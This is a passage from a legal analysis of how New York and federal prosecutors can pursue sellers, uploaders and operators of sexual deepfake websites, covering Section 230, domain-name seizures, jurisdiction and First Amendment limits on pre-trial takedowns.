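The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a federal crime to publish a digital forgery of an identifiable adult without consent. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Jersey, the image must also not depict a matter of public concern, and the posting must be "meant to cause harm" or actually harm the person.

The second condition makes the federal crime a much better fit for the seller. Prosecutors could ignore his motives and ask the actress how the video harmed her. The Act counts psychological, financial and reputational harm. Harm could be harder to prove for people who do not know the videos exist, and they may be a large share of the 1,200.

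The Act's definition of a digital forgery also expressly includes images made with AI, whether or not they alter an existing picture. But a reasonable person must be unable to distinguish the image from an authentic one, so a crude fake would not qualify. A seller might argue that nobody could mistake a video for a real one on a site full of videos advertised as deepfakes, but prosecutors would answer that the test concerns the video itself.

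| | New York law now | Bill A7855 | TAKE IT DOWN Act, adult victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Intended | Not needed for the basic crime | Intended or actual |
| Profit motive | Not mentioned | Makes the crime a felony | Not mentioned |
| Fabricated images | "Created or altered by digitization" | Same | Made by AI or other software and indistinguishable from real |
| Public-interest exclusion | Published for a legitimate public purpose | Same | Depicts a matter of public concern |
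| Maximum prison or jail term | 364 days | 364 days for the basic crime, 4 years for the middle degree, 7 for the highest | 2 years |

Bragg could refer a suspect to federal prosecutors, who could charge the seller without having to prove why he sold the video.

### Creators, buyers and uploaders

According to Cole, Bragg told "the people who are creating and publishing this content" that they were committing a crime. That is true of people who do both. Someone who makes a deepfake and keeps it to himself does not violate the intimate-image law, which requires dissemination. Sending the video to a customer or uploading it counts as dissemination.

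A buyer who only downloads a video has not disseminated it. Someone who commissions a video is at greater legal risk, because New York holds people responsible for crimes they ask others to commit. But the state makes an exception for conduct that is "necessarily incidental" to another person's crime, which could protect a buyer because every sale requires one. A customer who passed the video on would face much greater risk.

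Uploaders are the most straightforward defendants. They chose the video and made it public, and Section 230 does not protect people from liability for their own content. If prosecutors can identify them, the main dispute will be over their intent.

### Can New York prosecute the people who run the sites?

Lane reports that Bragg, speaking of "the infrastructure of crime", called the people hosting the content "a very consequential place to be". He could have meant the website operators or the companies whose servers store the files. Section 230 protects both, but operators can lose that protection more easily.

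The definition of publishing in New York law includes allowing the public access to an image, so on its own it could cover an operator who never uploaded a video. But Section 230, a federal law, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, and it overrides any state law that would impose liability on that basis. New York's intimate-image law also includes a clause that preserves this protection.

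Congress made an exception to this immunity for federal criminal law, so an operator could be immune from prosecution by Bragg but still face federal charges. Federal prosecutors would have to prove that the operator knowingly published the deepfakes, which would be easier against someone who runs a site devoted to them than against a general web host.

Section 230 protects a service only from liability for other people's content. An operator who creates or develops the content, even in part, is responsible for it. Two California cases from 2016 show how much the operator's conduct can matter.

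Kevin Bollaert, the defendant in *People v. Bollaert*, ran a website where people posted nude photos of others without their consent. He required users to supply the victim's full name, age, location and a link to her Facebook profile. Through a second website, he charged victims up to $350 to have the photos taken down. A jury convicted him of identity theft and extortion, and he argued on appeal that Section 230 protected him. The appeals court upheld the convictions, holding that he had helped to develop the illegal content by designing the site to require private information about the victims.

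In *People v. Ferrer*, California charged Carl Ferrer, the chief executive of the classified advertising site Backpage, and two of its owners with pimping because the company took money for advertisements that prosecutors said were for prostitution. A trial judge dismissed the charges in December 2016 because customers had written the advertisements, and he considered accepting and charging for them to be the ordinary work of a publisher. The defendants' profits and their alleged knowledge of what the advertisements were for did not change his decision.

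California filed new charges, and in 2017 another judge dismissed the pimping counts but allowed the money-laundering counts to proceed. That ruling suggests another way for a state to prosecute a site's operators. In 2018 Ferrer pleaded guilty to conspiring to facilitate prostitution, a federal charge that Section 230 did not block. Congress amended Section 230 that year to allow some state prosecutions over sex trafficking and prostitution, but the amendment did not cover intimate images.

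New York's highest court has been closer to *Ferrer* than to *Bollaert*. In *Shiamili v. Real Estate Group of New York*, a 2011 civil case, the operators of a website had turned a user's allegedly defamatory comment into a separate post, adding a headline and a mocking illustration of the man it attacked. The court held 4–3 that Section 230 still protected them because they had not materially contributed to the defamation in the comment itself.

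If the 12 sites only let other people upload and sell videos, their operators have a strong defence to a charge under the intimate-image law, even if they took a share of every sale and knew what they were selling. That defence would fail for any video they made themselves. It would also be weaker if they commissioned videos or, as Bollaert did, required uploaders to name the victim. Bradbury reports that at least one site let visitors make their own deepfakes. This could matter because an operator whose software produces the image has a much weaker claim that the content is entirely someone else's. Courts have not settled how Section 230 applies to AI-generated material.

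The companies that rent out servers would be even harder to prosecute. They do not choose the videos, and they usually have thousands of customers who have nothing to do with pornography. Proving that such a company intended to harm an actress would be almost impossible. A warning from Bragg's office might show that a host knew about the videos, but courts have generally held that Section 230 still applies after a service learns of unlawful content. If prosecutors do not know who runs a site, getting the host's billing records may be more useful than charging the host.

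## How can a Manhattan court take away a website's address?

A court takes away a website's address by ordering a company that keeps domain name records to change the record for that address. Most of these companies are outside New York, and a New York warrant has no automatic force outside the state. Prosecutors in Manhattan and Brooklyn have still seized hundreds of domains since 2023, so the companies evidently tend to comply.

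### From an address to a page

When someone types example.com into a browser, the browser makes several lookups to find the site's IP address, a number that identifies a server on the internet.

The browser sends the domain name to a resolver, a computer that does these lookups for many users. Internet providers and companies such as Google run resolvers. If the resolver has not looked up the name recently, it queries one of the root servers, which direct it to the registry for the name's ending. The registry for .com is the American company Verisign. Its master list gives the name servers for each domain, which are the computers that hold the website's IP address, but not the address itself. The resolver gets the address from a name server and passes it to the browser, which then requests the page from the host's server.

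The site's operator buys the domain name through a registrar, which records the buyer as the "registrant" and tells the registry which name servers to list. An operator can use one company as registrar, another for name servers and a third as host. Many operators also put a delivery network such as Cloudflare in front of the host. The browser then gets the delivery network's IP address, so outsiders cannot easily tell where the files are stored.

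Resolvers store answers to save time. Verisign lets them keep a .com domain's list of name servers for up to two days, so after a seizure some visitors may still reach the old site while others see the notice.

### What a seizure changes

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) is the nonprofit organisation that coordinates the naming system. Its *Guidance for Preparing Domain Name Orders, Seizures & Takedowns* (2012) is a checklist for lawyers and police who need a domain changed but may not know how the system works. ICANN's technical staff based the checklist on their experience with American court orders.

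A court order can replace the registrant with a law-enforcement agency, which may then have to pay the annual fee. It can also move the name to another registrar. A lock on the registration stops the previous owner from transferring the name or changing its settings. Deleting the name would be a mistake, because anyone could then register it, including the previous owner.

Visitors notice only the change to the name servers. ICANN describes three ways to make that change. The registry can stop giving out any name servers for the domain, so visitors see an error saying the site does not exist. It can list name servers that lead to a notice, which is the option the Manhattan District Attorney's Office chose. Or it can list name servers that lead to a substitute server under the investigators' control. Investigators have used substitute servers against networks of hacked computers, which keep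 contacting the same domain for instructions.

Some domains also carry digital signatures that help resolvers detect forged answers. If nobody removes or replaces the signing keys during a seizure, resolvers that check signatures will reject the new answer, and visitors will get an error message instead of the notice.

| Part of the site | Who controls it | After a seizure with a notice |
|---|---|---|
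| Registration record | Registrar | New registrant, a lock, or both |
| List of name servers | Registry | Leads to the notice |
| Files and customer database | Operator, on the host's server | No change |
| Operator's other domains | Their registrars | No change unless the order lists them |
| Videos already downloaded | Buyers and viewers | No change |

Email addresses that end in the seized name also stop working for the operator, because email uses the same naming system.

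The records behind a domain may be more useful to investigators than the domain itself. Registrars usually hold the customer's billing details, even when the customer has paid to keep them out of the public directory. ICANN advises investigators who want these records to request them from the company that holds them at the same time as the seizure. Bragg's office has not said whether it did so.

A sealed order can make a seizure harder to carry out because it may forbid the registry from contacting the registrar, whose help it needs to change the registrant's details. ICANN also complains that orders often omit how long a seizure should last.

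A domain can serve many unrelated websites, so a seizure can affect people who have done nothing wrong. In February 2011 federal agents seized mooo.com, a domain that a free service shared among its users, and about 84,000 websites briefly showed a notice accusing them of child pornography. In an ICANN blog post, *The Value of Assessing Collateral Damage Before Requesting a Domain Seizure*, Piscitello (2013) urged investigators to check for such damage first and said that ICANN did not endorse seizure as the remedy for every abuse. The risk seems low for the 12 Manhattan domains if, as the office says, the sites contained almost nothing but NCII.

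### The probable legal route

The court order in the Manhattan case is not public, but it was most likely a search warrant under article 690 of New York's Criminal Procedure Law. The best evidence is a Brooklyn case. The Brooklyn District Attorney's Office's *Joint Investigation Disrupts Cryptocurrency Scam that Used Facebook Advertisements and Scam Websites* (2025) says that prosecutors executed "a series of warrants" to seize more than 100 domains and 17 accounts at registrars. Bragg's office refers only to a "court order", which is consistent with a warrant because Public.Law's *N.Y. Criminal Procedure Law Section 690.05* defines a search warrant as a court order. The section also allows a district attorney to apply for one.

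The site's owner has no part in the application. The prosecutor or police officer must swear to it, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. Criminal Procedure Law Section 690.35*. The judge may question witnesses under oath, and Public.Law's *N.Y. Criminal Procedure Law Section 690.40* requires the court to record or summarise what they say. The judge then decides whether there is "reasonable cause" to believe that police will find property they are allowed to seize. New York courts treat this as equivalent to probable cause, a far lower standard than the proof a conviction requires. The owner can object only after losing the domain, which is one reason such seizures raise constitutional questions.

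An investigator might swear that she visited a deepfake site on a certain day and found a video for sale under a well-known actress's name, and that the actress said she had never agreed to it. The judge would still need some reason to believe that the seller intended to harm someone. The seller's best defence is that he only wanted money, but it helps him much less at this stage because he isn't there to raise it.

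Police can seize, among other things, anything someone has used "to commit or conceal the commission of an offense", according to the New York State Senate's *Search warrants; property subject to seizure thereunder*. The offense can be a misdemeanor if it breaks New York law. FindLaw's *CPL § 690.10 Search warrants; property subject to seizure thereunder* shows that police can also seize evidence, but that ground suits a site's files better than its name, because proving that a domain existed doesn't require redirecting it.

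New York's main forfeiture statute, which lets prosecutors permanently take the proceeds and tools of crime, covers only felonies, so a case based on the intimate-image law alone, a misdemeanor, would not qualify. A warrant gives the office control of seized property but not ownership. Under *N.Y. Criminal Procedure Law Section 690.55*, as published by Public.Law, a court can leave the property with the agency that applied for the warrant, on condition that the agency returns it to that court or hands it to another court if ordered to.

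The warrant procedure, which the legislature adopted around 1970, does not suit domain names well. It directs a police officer to search a place, a vehicle or a person and deliver what he finds to the court, but a domain name is not a physical object that he can bring there. Prosecutors might argue that the "premises" are the offices or computers of the registry or registrar, and that changing the domain's record amounts to delivery.

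An owner could also argue that a domain name is not property, a question on which American courts have disagreed. In *Network Solutions v. Umbro* (2000), Virginia's highest court refused to let a creditor take a debtor's domain names because it considered them part of a contract for the registrar's services. In *Kremen v. Cohen* (2003), a federal appeals court in California held that the owner of sex.com had a property right in the name and could sue the registrar for giving it to a thief. Prosecutors would probably win this argument in a New York court, because the state's general definition of personal property includes everything a person can own except land.

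Federal prosecutors have a firmer legal basis for seizing domain names than New York prosecutors do. A 2008 statute specifically allowed the seizure of domain names over copyright and trademark violations without first hearing from the owner, as Ifrah Law (2013) explains in a guide for businesses. In the June 2026 deepfake case, a federal judge issued a warrant after finding probable cause that the domains were being used to violate the TAKE IT DOWN Act, according to the Justice Department. New York's article 690 has no comparable provision for domain names.

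### Is "accessible from Manhattan" enough?

Cole quotes Bragg's claim that his office can act if a site is "accessible from Manhattan". That is probably close to the truth for getting a warrant, but it is too broad for convicting someone.

Under section 20.20 of the Criminal Procedure Law, New York can prosecute a person for a state crime if conduct in the state establishes at least one element of it, even if the person was elsewhere at the time. If a seller in another country sends a deepfake to a customer in Manhattan, prosecutors could argue that he disseminated it in Manhattan because the customer received it there. Section 20.40 applies a similar test to counties, so the sale could also let Bragg prosecute the seller in Manhattan. One of Bragg's investigators could supply the evidence by buying a video.

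The argument is weaker if prosecutors can show only that the page would load in Manhattan. They could point out that publishing includes allowing the public access to an image, and that the public in Manhattan had access. The seller could respond that he published the video where he uploaded it. New York's highest court has not settled this question under the intimate-image law.

Prosecutors can sometimes rely on the effects of a crime instead. If a man in New Jersey shoots and kills someone across the state line in New York, New York can try him because the death occurred there. But that rule applies only when the harmful result is an element of the crime, and the intimate-image law requires only an intent to harm. The rule therefore would not help Bragg even if the actress lived in Manhattan and suffered greatly.

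A county can also prosecute conduct elsewhere in the state that the defendant knew was likely to have a "particular effect" on the county. New York's highest court has read this rule narrowly. In *Steingut v. Gold* (1977), Brooklyn prosecutors had indicted the speaker of the State Assembly and his son for allegedly promising in Manhattan to help a man get a public post if he helped with the son's Brooklyn campaign. The court stopped the case because the prosecutors had not shown concrete harm to Brooklyn. Under that test, harm to one resident might not be enough.

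Prosecutors can apply for a warrant to a court with preliminary jurisdiction over the offence, so a sale or a viewing in Manhattan would probably be enough to let them apply to a Manhattan judge. The judge needs only reasonable cause to issue the warrant. At trial, the prosecution must prove New York's jurisdiction beyond a reasonable doubt if the defendant disputes it, though a lower standard applies to the choice of county.

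Whether people in Manhattan can open the site has no bearing on whether the company that controls the domain has to obey that judge.

### Companies outside New York

Verisign is based in Virginia, and the large registrars GoDaddy and Namecheap are based in Arizona. A warrant from the New York City Criminal Court can be executed "anywhere in the state", according to the New York State Senate's *Search warrants; where executable*. That wording does not authorise an officer to search an office in Virginia. A federal seizure warrant, by contrast, can reach property in other states.

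Prosecutors have several ways to reach a company based outside New York. If the company does business in New York, they can deliver the order to it and argue that it must obey a New York court. They can also ask prosecutors in the company's home state to obtain a warrant there, or work with a federal agency. Federal law lets state judges issue warrants for emails and account records that companies hold elsewhere, but it deals with disclosing information and does not clearly cover changing who controls a domain.

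The simplest way is for the registrar to cooperate. For endings such as .com, ICANN requires registrars' customer contracts to say that the registrar will transfer or change a name when it receives an order from a court "of competent jurisdiction". A registrar could argue that a Manhattan criminal court lacks jurisdiction over it, but few would, because they would have to pay lawyers to defend a customer who brings in perhaps $15 a year and is accused of selling fake pornography of real women.

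Prosecutors can approach either the registrar or the registry, and the choice matters when the registrar is abroad. In February 2012, federal prosecutors in Maryland seized bodog.com, the address of an online gambling company. The registrar was Canadian, so they took their warrant to Verisign, which kept the master list of .com names in Virginia. A foreign operator who buys a .com name from a foreign registrar still depends on this American registry.

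A New York court usually cannot compel the registry that runs a country ending. The registry for .ru names, for example, is in Russia. ICANN notes that registries and registrars may hesitate to act on a request they cannot verify, especially one from a foreign court. The conduct may also be legal in the registry's country. A district attorney can seek help from a foreign government, normally through the US Justice Department, but that takes time, and the foreign authorities may not consider a misdemeanor worth the effort.

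The ending of a web address does not reliably show whether an American company controls that ending. The ending .cc belongs to the Cocos Islands, an Australian territory, but a subsidiary of the American company Verisign runs its registry. Without the full list of seized names, outsiders cannot tell how many of the 12 had endings that an American company controls.

A 2014 dispute can make country endings sound even safer than they are, because it concerned entire endings, such as every address in .ir, and did not protect individual websites that use them. People with court judgments against Iran, Syria and North Korea over terrorist attacks tried to collect by taking the three countries' endings. ICANN argued that nobody could seize these in court, as Lever (2014) reported in *Country Web domains can't be seized*. CircleID (2014) contrasted that position with federal cybersquatting law and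 the government's practice of seizing individual domains. An appeals court sided with ICANN in 2016 without deciding whether the endings were property.

### Kentucky's 141 gambling domains

Kentucky faced a legal fight when it tried to take over website addresses. In August 2008 the state asked a court in Franklin County for control of 141 domain names belonging to online gambling sites. Almost all the businesses and registrars were outside Kentucky. The state relied on a law that let it confiscate illegal "gambling devices", which had mostly meant things like slot machines.

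Judge Thomas Wingate heard only from Kentucky's lawyers before ordering the registrars to transfer the names in September. Trade groups and lawyers for some of the domains then objected, but Wingate ruled against them in October. He held that domain names were property and gambling devices, and that his court had power over them because the names brought casinos into the homes of people in Kentucky. A site could keep its name if it blocked visitors from the state.

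Wingate's reasoning was a stronger form of the "accessible from Manhattan" argument, because he used a site's accessibility to justify power over the domain itself. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and other civil liberties organisations told the appeals court that he had no authority over registrars outside Kentucky. They argued that if Kentucky could take a domain because people there could open the site, any other government with a law against the site's contents could do the same.

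The Kentucky Court of Appeals blocked the seizure in January 2009 by two votes to one. It held that a domain name was not a gambling device and avoided most of the constitutional arguments. In March 2010 the Kentucky Supreme Court overturned that decision because none of the challengers had standing, the legal right to bring the challenge. The trade groups had refused to identify the site owners they represented, and the lawyers claimed to represent the domain names, which cannot hire a lawyer. The court acknowledged that their arguments might have merit and said that an owner who came forward could try again.

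The state won, but the ruling did not establish that it could take the names. Large sites on the list, including PokerStars and Full Tilt Poker, kept operating at the same addresses. In April 2011 federal prosecutors in Manhattan seized both domains in a criminal case, and visitors saw a government notice the same day. Kentucky had more success when it sued for money. In 2021 the owner of PokerStars agreed to pay $300 million to settle a separate lawsuit over Kentucky players' losses.

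Bragg's office has an easier argument than Kentucky had on the point that Kentucky lost in the appeals court. New York's warrant law covers any personal property used to commit an offence, so the office does not have to show that a domain name is a special kind of device. But the Kentucky Supreme Court never decided whether a state can seize a domain through a registrar outside its borders, and New York's power to do so remains open to challenge.

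The ruling on standing helps prosecutors in practice, because the people best placed to challenge the Manhattan seizure have a strong reason not to. To contest it, an operator would probably have to come forward as the owner of a site that prosecutors call criminal.

### Earlier seizures in New York City

Bragg's office had used this method before its Cyber Crime Bureau existed. In June 2023 it seized the domain of Coin Dispute Network, a business that offered to recover people's lost cryptocurrency for a fee. The Manhattan District Attorney's Office (2024) alleged that the business was a sham and announced theft and fraud charges against the man it accused of running it. Federal agents had helped arrest him in Las Vegas 13 months after the seizure.

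From what is public, the 12 stolen-card domains that the office took in September 2025 had a clearer connection to New York than the deepfake sites do. The card sites' victims included tens of thousands of New Yorkers, according to the announcement that 100percentbronx reposted. The office has not said how many of the roughly 1,200 people in the deepfakes live in the state.

Brooklyn's prosecutors have used domain seizures more often, mostly against fake investment sites. One of their first cases, like Bragg's, began with a victim's report. In March 2023, a 51-year-old woman told police that she had lost $22,680 on a bogus cryptocurrency platform. Investigators followed the payments and domain records to a network of about 80 domains. *Brooklyn District Attorney Eric Gonzalez Announces Disruption of “Pig Butchering” Operation* (2024) reports that the Brooklyn District Attorney's Office seized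 the 21 that were still active, along with three virtual servers. The person who had cashed out the money was beyond American jurisdiction, possibly in China, and the office acknowledged that a local prosecutor would struggle to charge such people or recover the money.

Two months later the office took 70 more domains under a court order. The office's *Brooklyn District Attorney Eric Gonzalez Announces Seizure of 70 Domains* (2024) explains that investigators had connected the sites through shared code, hosting, registrars and an identical login page, and believed the operation came from Russia. The seized addresses led to a warning, and several victims who were about to send more money called the office after seeing it. A notice on a deepfake site doesn't help victims in this way, because most of the site's visitors are customers and the women in the videos may never see it.

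The Brooklyn office seized another 70 domains from the same scheme that December. This time it also took over the mail server the scammers used and emailed about 1,200 addresses found there to warn people to stop paying, according to the Brooklyn District Attorney's Office's *Brooklyn District Attorney’s Virtual Currency Unit Developed New Technique* (2024). If a deepfake marketplace kept customer or seller accounts on its server, investigators could learn far more from seizing the server than from seizing the domain name.

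The largest Brooklyn operation came a month after Bragg's announcement. *Brooklyn DA’s office disrupts crypto scam targeting Russian community* (Greig, 2026) reports that the Brooklyn district attorney's office and the FBI seized or disrupted 241 domains and 112 servers and executed search warrants in several countries. A local prosecutor can therefore reach foreign infrastructure, but this one had federal help and a three-year investigation into thefts worth millions of dollars. Bragg's office has not mentioned a federal partner in the deepfake case, and the only crime it has publicly cited is a misdemeanor.

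## Does seizing a website before trial violate free speech or due process?

New York can probably punish people for publishing sexual deepfakes without violating the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech, but it is less certain that a court can take down a whole website before its owner has had a hearing. The US Supreme Court lets police take one copy of a book or film as evidence but requires a hearing before the government takes every copy out of circulation. The prosecutors' best argument for the seizure is that the 12 sites contained almost nothing lawful.

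### Can a state punish people for sharing intimate images?

The First Amendment applies to the states and protects pictures as well as words. It does not protect a few kinds of speech, including obscenity, defamation, fraud and true threats. When a law restricts other speech because of its content, judges usually apply strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Some laws get intermediate scrutiny, which requires only that the law serve an important interest and not restrict much more speech than necessary.

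State supreme courts have upheld laws against sharing real intimate images under both tests. The Illinois Supreme Court used the easier one in *The People of the State of Illinois v. Bethany Austin* (2019). Austin shared an iCloud account with her fiancé, so his messages, including nude photos from a neighbour, also arrived on her iPad. After the couple split up, he told family and friends that Austin was crazy and no longer cooked or did chores. She wrote a letter giving her side and enclosed four of the photos. Prosecutors charged her with a felony under a law that, unlike New York's, did not require an intent to harm.

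Illinois asked its supreme court to treat such images as a new category of unprotected speech. The court refused, but it upheld the law by five votes to two. According to the legal blog Smithblawg, the judges chose intermediate scrutiny because they saw the law as a rule about how people distribute an image, and because they considered the images a purely private matter, so restricting them posed little threat to public debate. The law firm Thompson Coburn says the judges then found that the law closely fit the harm and posed only a slim risk to legitimate speech.

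In *State v. VanBuren*, Vermont's Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny to the state's ban on sharing nude images without consent and upheld it. The defendant had got into a man's Facebook account, found nude photos that another woman had sent him, and posted them publicly. The court ended the prosecution in 2019 because prosecutors had not shown that the woman in the photos, who was not in a relationship with the man, could reasonably expect him to keep them private.

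Michael Casillas used a former girlfriend's passwords to find a video of her having sex with someone else, then shared it. The Minnesota Court of Appeals overturned his conviction and struck down the law he was convicted under because it did not require an intent to harm and used a negligence standard. The state's highest court reversed that decision in *State v Casillas* (2020), holding that the law survived strict scrutiny.

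New York's law would meet only half of the appeals court's objection, because it requires an intent to harm but still allows a conviction when the publisher merely should have known that the person did not consent. The intent requirement makes the law easier to defend, but it also makes it harder to convict a seller who only wanted money. The pending bill would remove that requirement from the basic crime, which would make the law harder to defend, though the Illinois and Minnesota rulings suggest that it could survive.

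The US Supreme Court declined to hear Austin's appeal in 2020 and has not settled which test applies.

### Does the privacy argument cover fabricated images?

The three state courts were protecting private images from exposure. The Illinois judges quoted the legal scholar Mary Anne Franks, who identified the wrong as "exposing a person's body against her will". A deepfake of an actress shows another performer's body or a computer-generated one, so it reveals nothing private about her. The Illinois law also covered only images that a reasonable person would know were meant to stay private, whereas a deepfake may be made from a public photo, such as one taken at a film premiere.

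New York would need to rely on a related interest, such as a person's control over the sexual use of her face and name. Bragg described the harm in these terms when he said the violations follow victims into their careers and personal lives.

The closest precedents involve children. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on realistic sexual images of imaginary minors, partly because no child was harmed in making them. It left in place a separate ban on altered photos of real children, noting that such photos affect real people's interests. The federal appeals court that covers New York relied on that distinction in *United States v. Hotaling* (2011), when it upheld the conviction of a man who had pasted girls' faces onto the bodies of nude adults, despite his argument that the bodies were not the girls' own.

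That reasoning helps New York, but adult pornography, unlike child sexual abuse material, is not an unprotected category of speech. Using AI to make an image does not remove its protection either. In August 2026 the federal appeals court in Chicago agreed that prosecutors could not charge a man with possessing AI-made sexual images of minors, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *U.S. v. Anderegg* (2026). The appeal concerned only the possession charge, so it does little to help someone accused of publishing.

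**Public figures.** In 1983 the pornographic magazine *Hustler* printed a fake advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell recalled having drunken sex with his mother. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that Falwell could not collect damages for emotional distress, because the parody made no claim that readers would take as fact. An American Enterprise Institute article applies the case to political deepfakes and stresses the court's view that crude caricature has long played a role in public debate.

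A deepfake seller who claimed to be doing the same thing would have a weaker argument than *Hustler* did. The magazine was mocking a man who preached about morality, while a typical celebrity deepfake is a realistic imitation of a woman having sex and makes no point about her. Fame does not make a person's sex life a public issue. A sexual video that ridiculed a politician's hypocrisy would be a harder case.

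**Labels.** The sites advertised their videos as deepfakes, so few customers can have believed they were real. This would be a good defence under a law that depends on deception. According to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*, a federal judge found that a social media influencer had no standing to challenge Minnesota's election deepfake law because he labelled his videos as parody and so would deceive nobody.

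New York's intimate-image law requires an altered image to be realistic, but it does not require anyone to be fooled. Labeling a video as fake also does little for the woman depicted, because her colleagues can still watch it. But if a video is labeled, the state cannot defend the prosecution as a punishment for lying, so it must rely more on the newer argument about a person's likeness.

Federal judges have been sceptical of laws against election deepfakes. In 2025, a court ruled against a California law, holding that the rise of AI did not justify abandoning established First Amendment principles, according to AEI. A judge struck down Hawaii's law in January 2026 because it restricted protected political speech, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Jeff Kosseff, a scholar of internet speech law, told MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) that a law about AI-made intimate images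 is probably much easier to defend.

### What have courts said about sexual deepfake laws?

Courts have said little so far, and the most prominent case involves toolmakers. In May 2026 Minnesota banned nudification technology. The law bars website operators and software developers from letting users create realistic images of an intimate body part that was not visible in the original photo, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). A company faces fines of up to $500,000 each time it allows this.

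Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued over Minnesota's law on 27 July, five days before it took effect. Techdirt's *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026) supports the suit and calls the law very badly drafted. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office responded in its brief that xAI was attacking the whole law before anyone had enforced it. To win such a challenge, xAI must show that the law's unconstitutional uses outweigh its constitutional ones, and the state said xAI had effectively conceded that many of the law's uses were constitutional.

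In September Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law. *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, reports his reasoning that a company that truly feared irreparable harm would have sued sooner. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, paused the law while xAI appeals. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), citing CBS Minnesota, reports that the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. Because the court gave no reasons, the pause is weak evidence of how the judges will rule on free speech.

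Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, expects the Minnesota case to clarify what an AI company must know or intend before a state can hold it liable. Minnesota's law imposes strict liability, so a company can be fined even if it tried to prevent the image. The Supreme Court ruled in 1959 that a city could not punish a bookseller for stocking an obscene book without showing that he knew what was in it. New York's law avoids that problem by requiring intentional publication and an intent to harm, so Bragg could still use it even if Minnesota loses.

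*A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, on Eric Goldman's blog, argues that Congress rushed the TAKE IT DOWN Act through despite serious concerns about free speech and due process. The first person convicted under the Act pleaded guilty, according to The New York Sun's *Federal Anti-Abuse Law Championed by Melania Trump Nabs First Convict*, so his case did not test those objections. No court appears to have decided whether the Act is constitutional. The judge who approved the federal domain seizure in June 2026 found probable cause that someone was breaking the Act, but that finding does not establish that the Act is constitutional.

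New York's highest court does not appear to have ruled on the intimate-image law's constitutionality either.

### When can the government take speech away before trial?

Even if New York may punish the publication of every video on the 12 sites, the Constitution limits how the state can remove them. A prior restraint is a government order that stops speech before a court has finally decided that the speech is unlawful, and courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. Unlike a prosecution after publication, a prior restraint silences the speaker before he can defend himself at trial. If the officials were wrong, the public loses lawful speech in the meantime.

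The Supreme Court worked out the rules for seizures in cases about obscenity, another kind of material that a state may ban. In *Marcus v. Search Warrant* (1961), a Missouri judge had let police seize "obscene" publications on an officer's word, without reading any of them. The police took about 11,000 copies of 280 publications from a distributor and several newsstands. Two months later, the judge decided that 180 of the 280 were not obscene. The Supreme Court held the procedure unconstitutional because it left officers to decide what to take.

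Kansas officials tried to be more careful. A judge there read parts of seven novels before approving a seizure, and the sheriff took 1,715 copies of 31 titles. The Supreme Court rejected that seizure too, in 1964, because the seller had no hearing before losing his whole stock.

Bragg's office was on the winning side of *Heller v. New York* (1973). At a prosecutor's request, a judge had watched all of Andy Warhol's film *Blue Movie* at a cinema and then signed a warrant to seize it. The Supreme Court held that police could take a single copy as evidence without first hearing from the cinema, as long as a judge had found probable cause and the cinema could get a prompt hearing afterwards. If the cinema had no other copy, the trial court should let it make one so it could keep showing the film. The justices said that seizing a film to block its exhibition was a very different matter.

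*Fort Wayne Books v. Indiana* (1989) is the hardest case for Bragg. Indiana prosecutors accused three adult bookshops of racketeering, a pattern of crimes, for repeatedly selling obscene material. A judge found probable cause without hearing from the owners, and the sheriff padlocked the shops and later removed their stock. Police can normally seize the tools of a crime on probable cause, but the Supreme Court held that this was not enough to take books and films out of circulation.

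States can move quickly without breaking these rules. In *Kingsley Books v. Brown* (1957), the Supreme Court upheld a New York procedure that let a judge temporarily forbid the sale of a book alleged to be obscene. The seller could demand a trial within a day, and the judge had to decide within two days of the trial's end.

### A site with almost nothing but deepfakes

A domain seizure looks more like padlocking a bookstore, as in *Fort Wayne Books*, than taking one copy of a film as evidence, as in *Heller*. Investigators can preserve a site as evidence by recording its pages and buying its videos, without stopping anyone else from seeing them. The Manhattan office seized the domains to stop distribution. It redirected every visitor to a notice and has promised to keep the sites from returning at other addresses.

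Prosecutors can point out that a judge approved the seizure. That answers part of the objection in *Marcus*, especially if the judge looked at a fair sample of each site, but a judge had also approved the padlocking in Indiana. The order would have a much sounder basis if the judge saw pages from all 12 sites than if the judge read an investigator's description of only one.

They can also argue that they took only a web address and left the operator free to publish the files elsewhere. The office's promise to pursue the sites if they move to new addresses undercuts that argument.

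A better argument is that the videos are easier to judge than allegedly obscene books. Whether a book is obscene depends partly on local standards and its literary value, so a police officer with a warrant can easily get it wrong, as the officers in Missouri did 180 times. A realistic sex video filed under a film star's name and advertised as a deepfake is much harder to misjudge.

The judge who watched *Blue Movie* could decide from the film itself whether it was probably obscene. But a judge can't tell from a deepfake whether its seller intended to harm the woman it depicts, and different sellers on the same site may have had different motives.

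Prosecutors will stress the continuing harm, since a deepfake gains viewers and copies for as long as it stays up, and a later conviction cannot undo that. But the Supreme Court applied its rules in obscenity cases even though delay let illegal sales continue. The argument is stronger for deepfakes because each video has an identifiable victim, and no Supreme Court case involves both this kind of continuing harm and an identifiable victim.

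They might also cite *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), in which Erie County's district attorney had moved to close an adult bookshop because customers were allegedly using it for sex and prostitution. The Supreme Court found no First Amendment violation because the state was targeting conduct that had nothing to do with books. Bragg's office acted because of what the sites published, which makes the case a poor comparison. When the case returned to New York's highest court, that court held that the state constitution gave the shop more protection. Officials had to show that closing it was no broader than necessary and that milder measures, such as arrests, would not solve the problem.

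An operator who is a foreigner living abroad may not be able to rely on all these cases. The Supreme Court said in 2020 that foreign citizens outside US territory do not have rights under the US Constitution, so a prosecutor could argue that such an operator has no First Amendment claim. Americans who used the site could assert their own right to receive speech, but they would have to admit in court what they had been watching.

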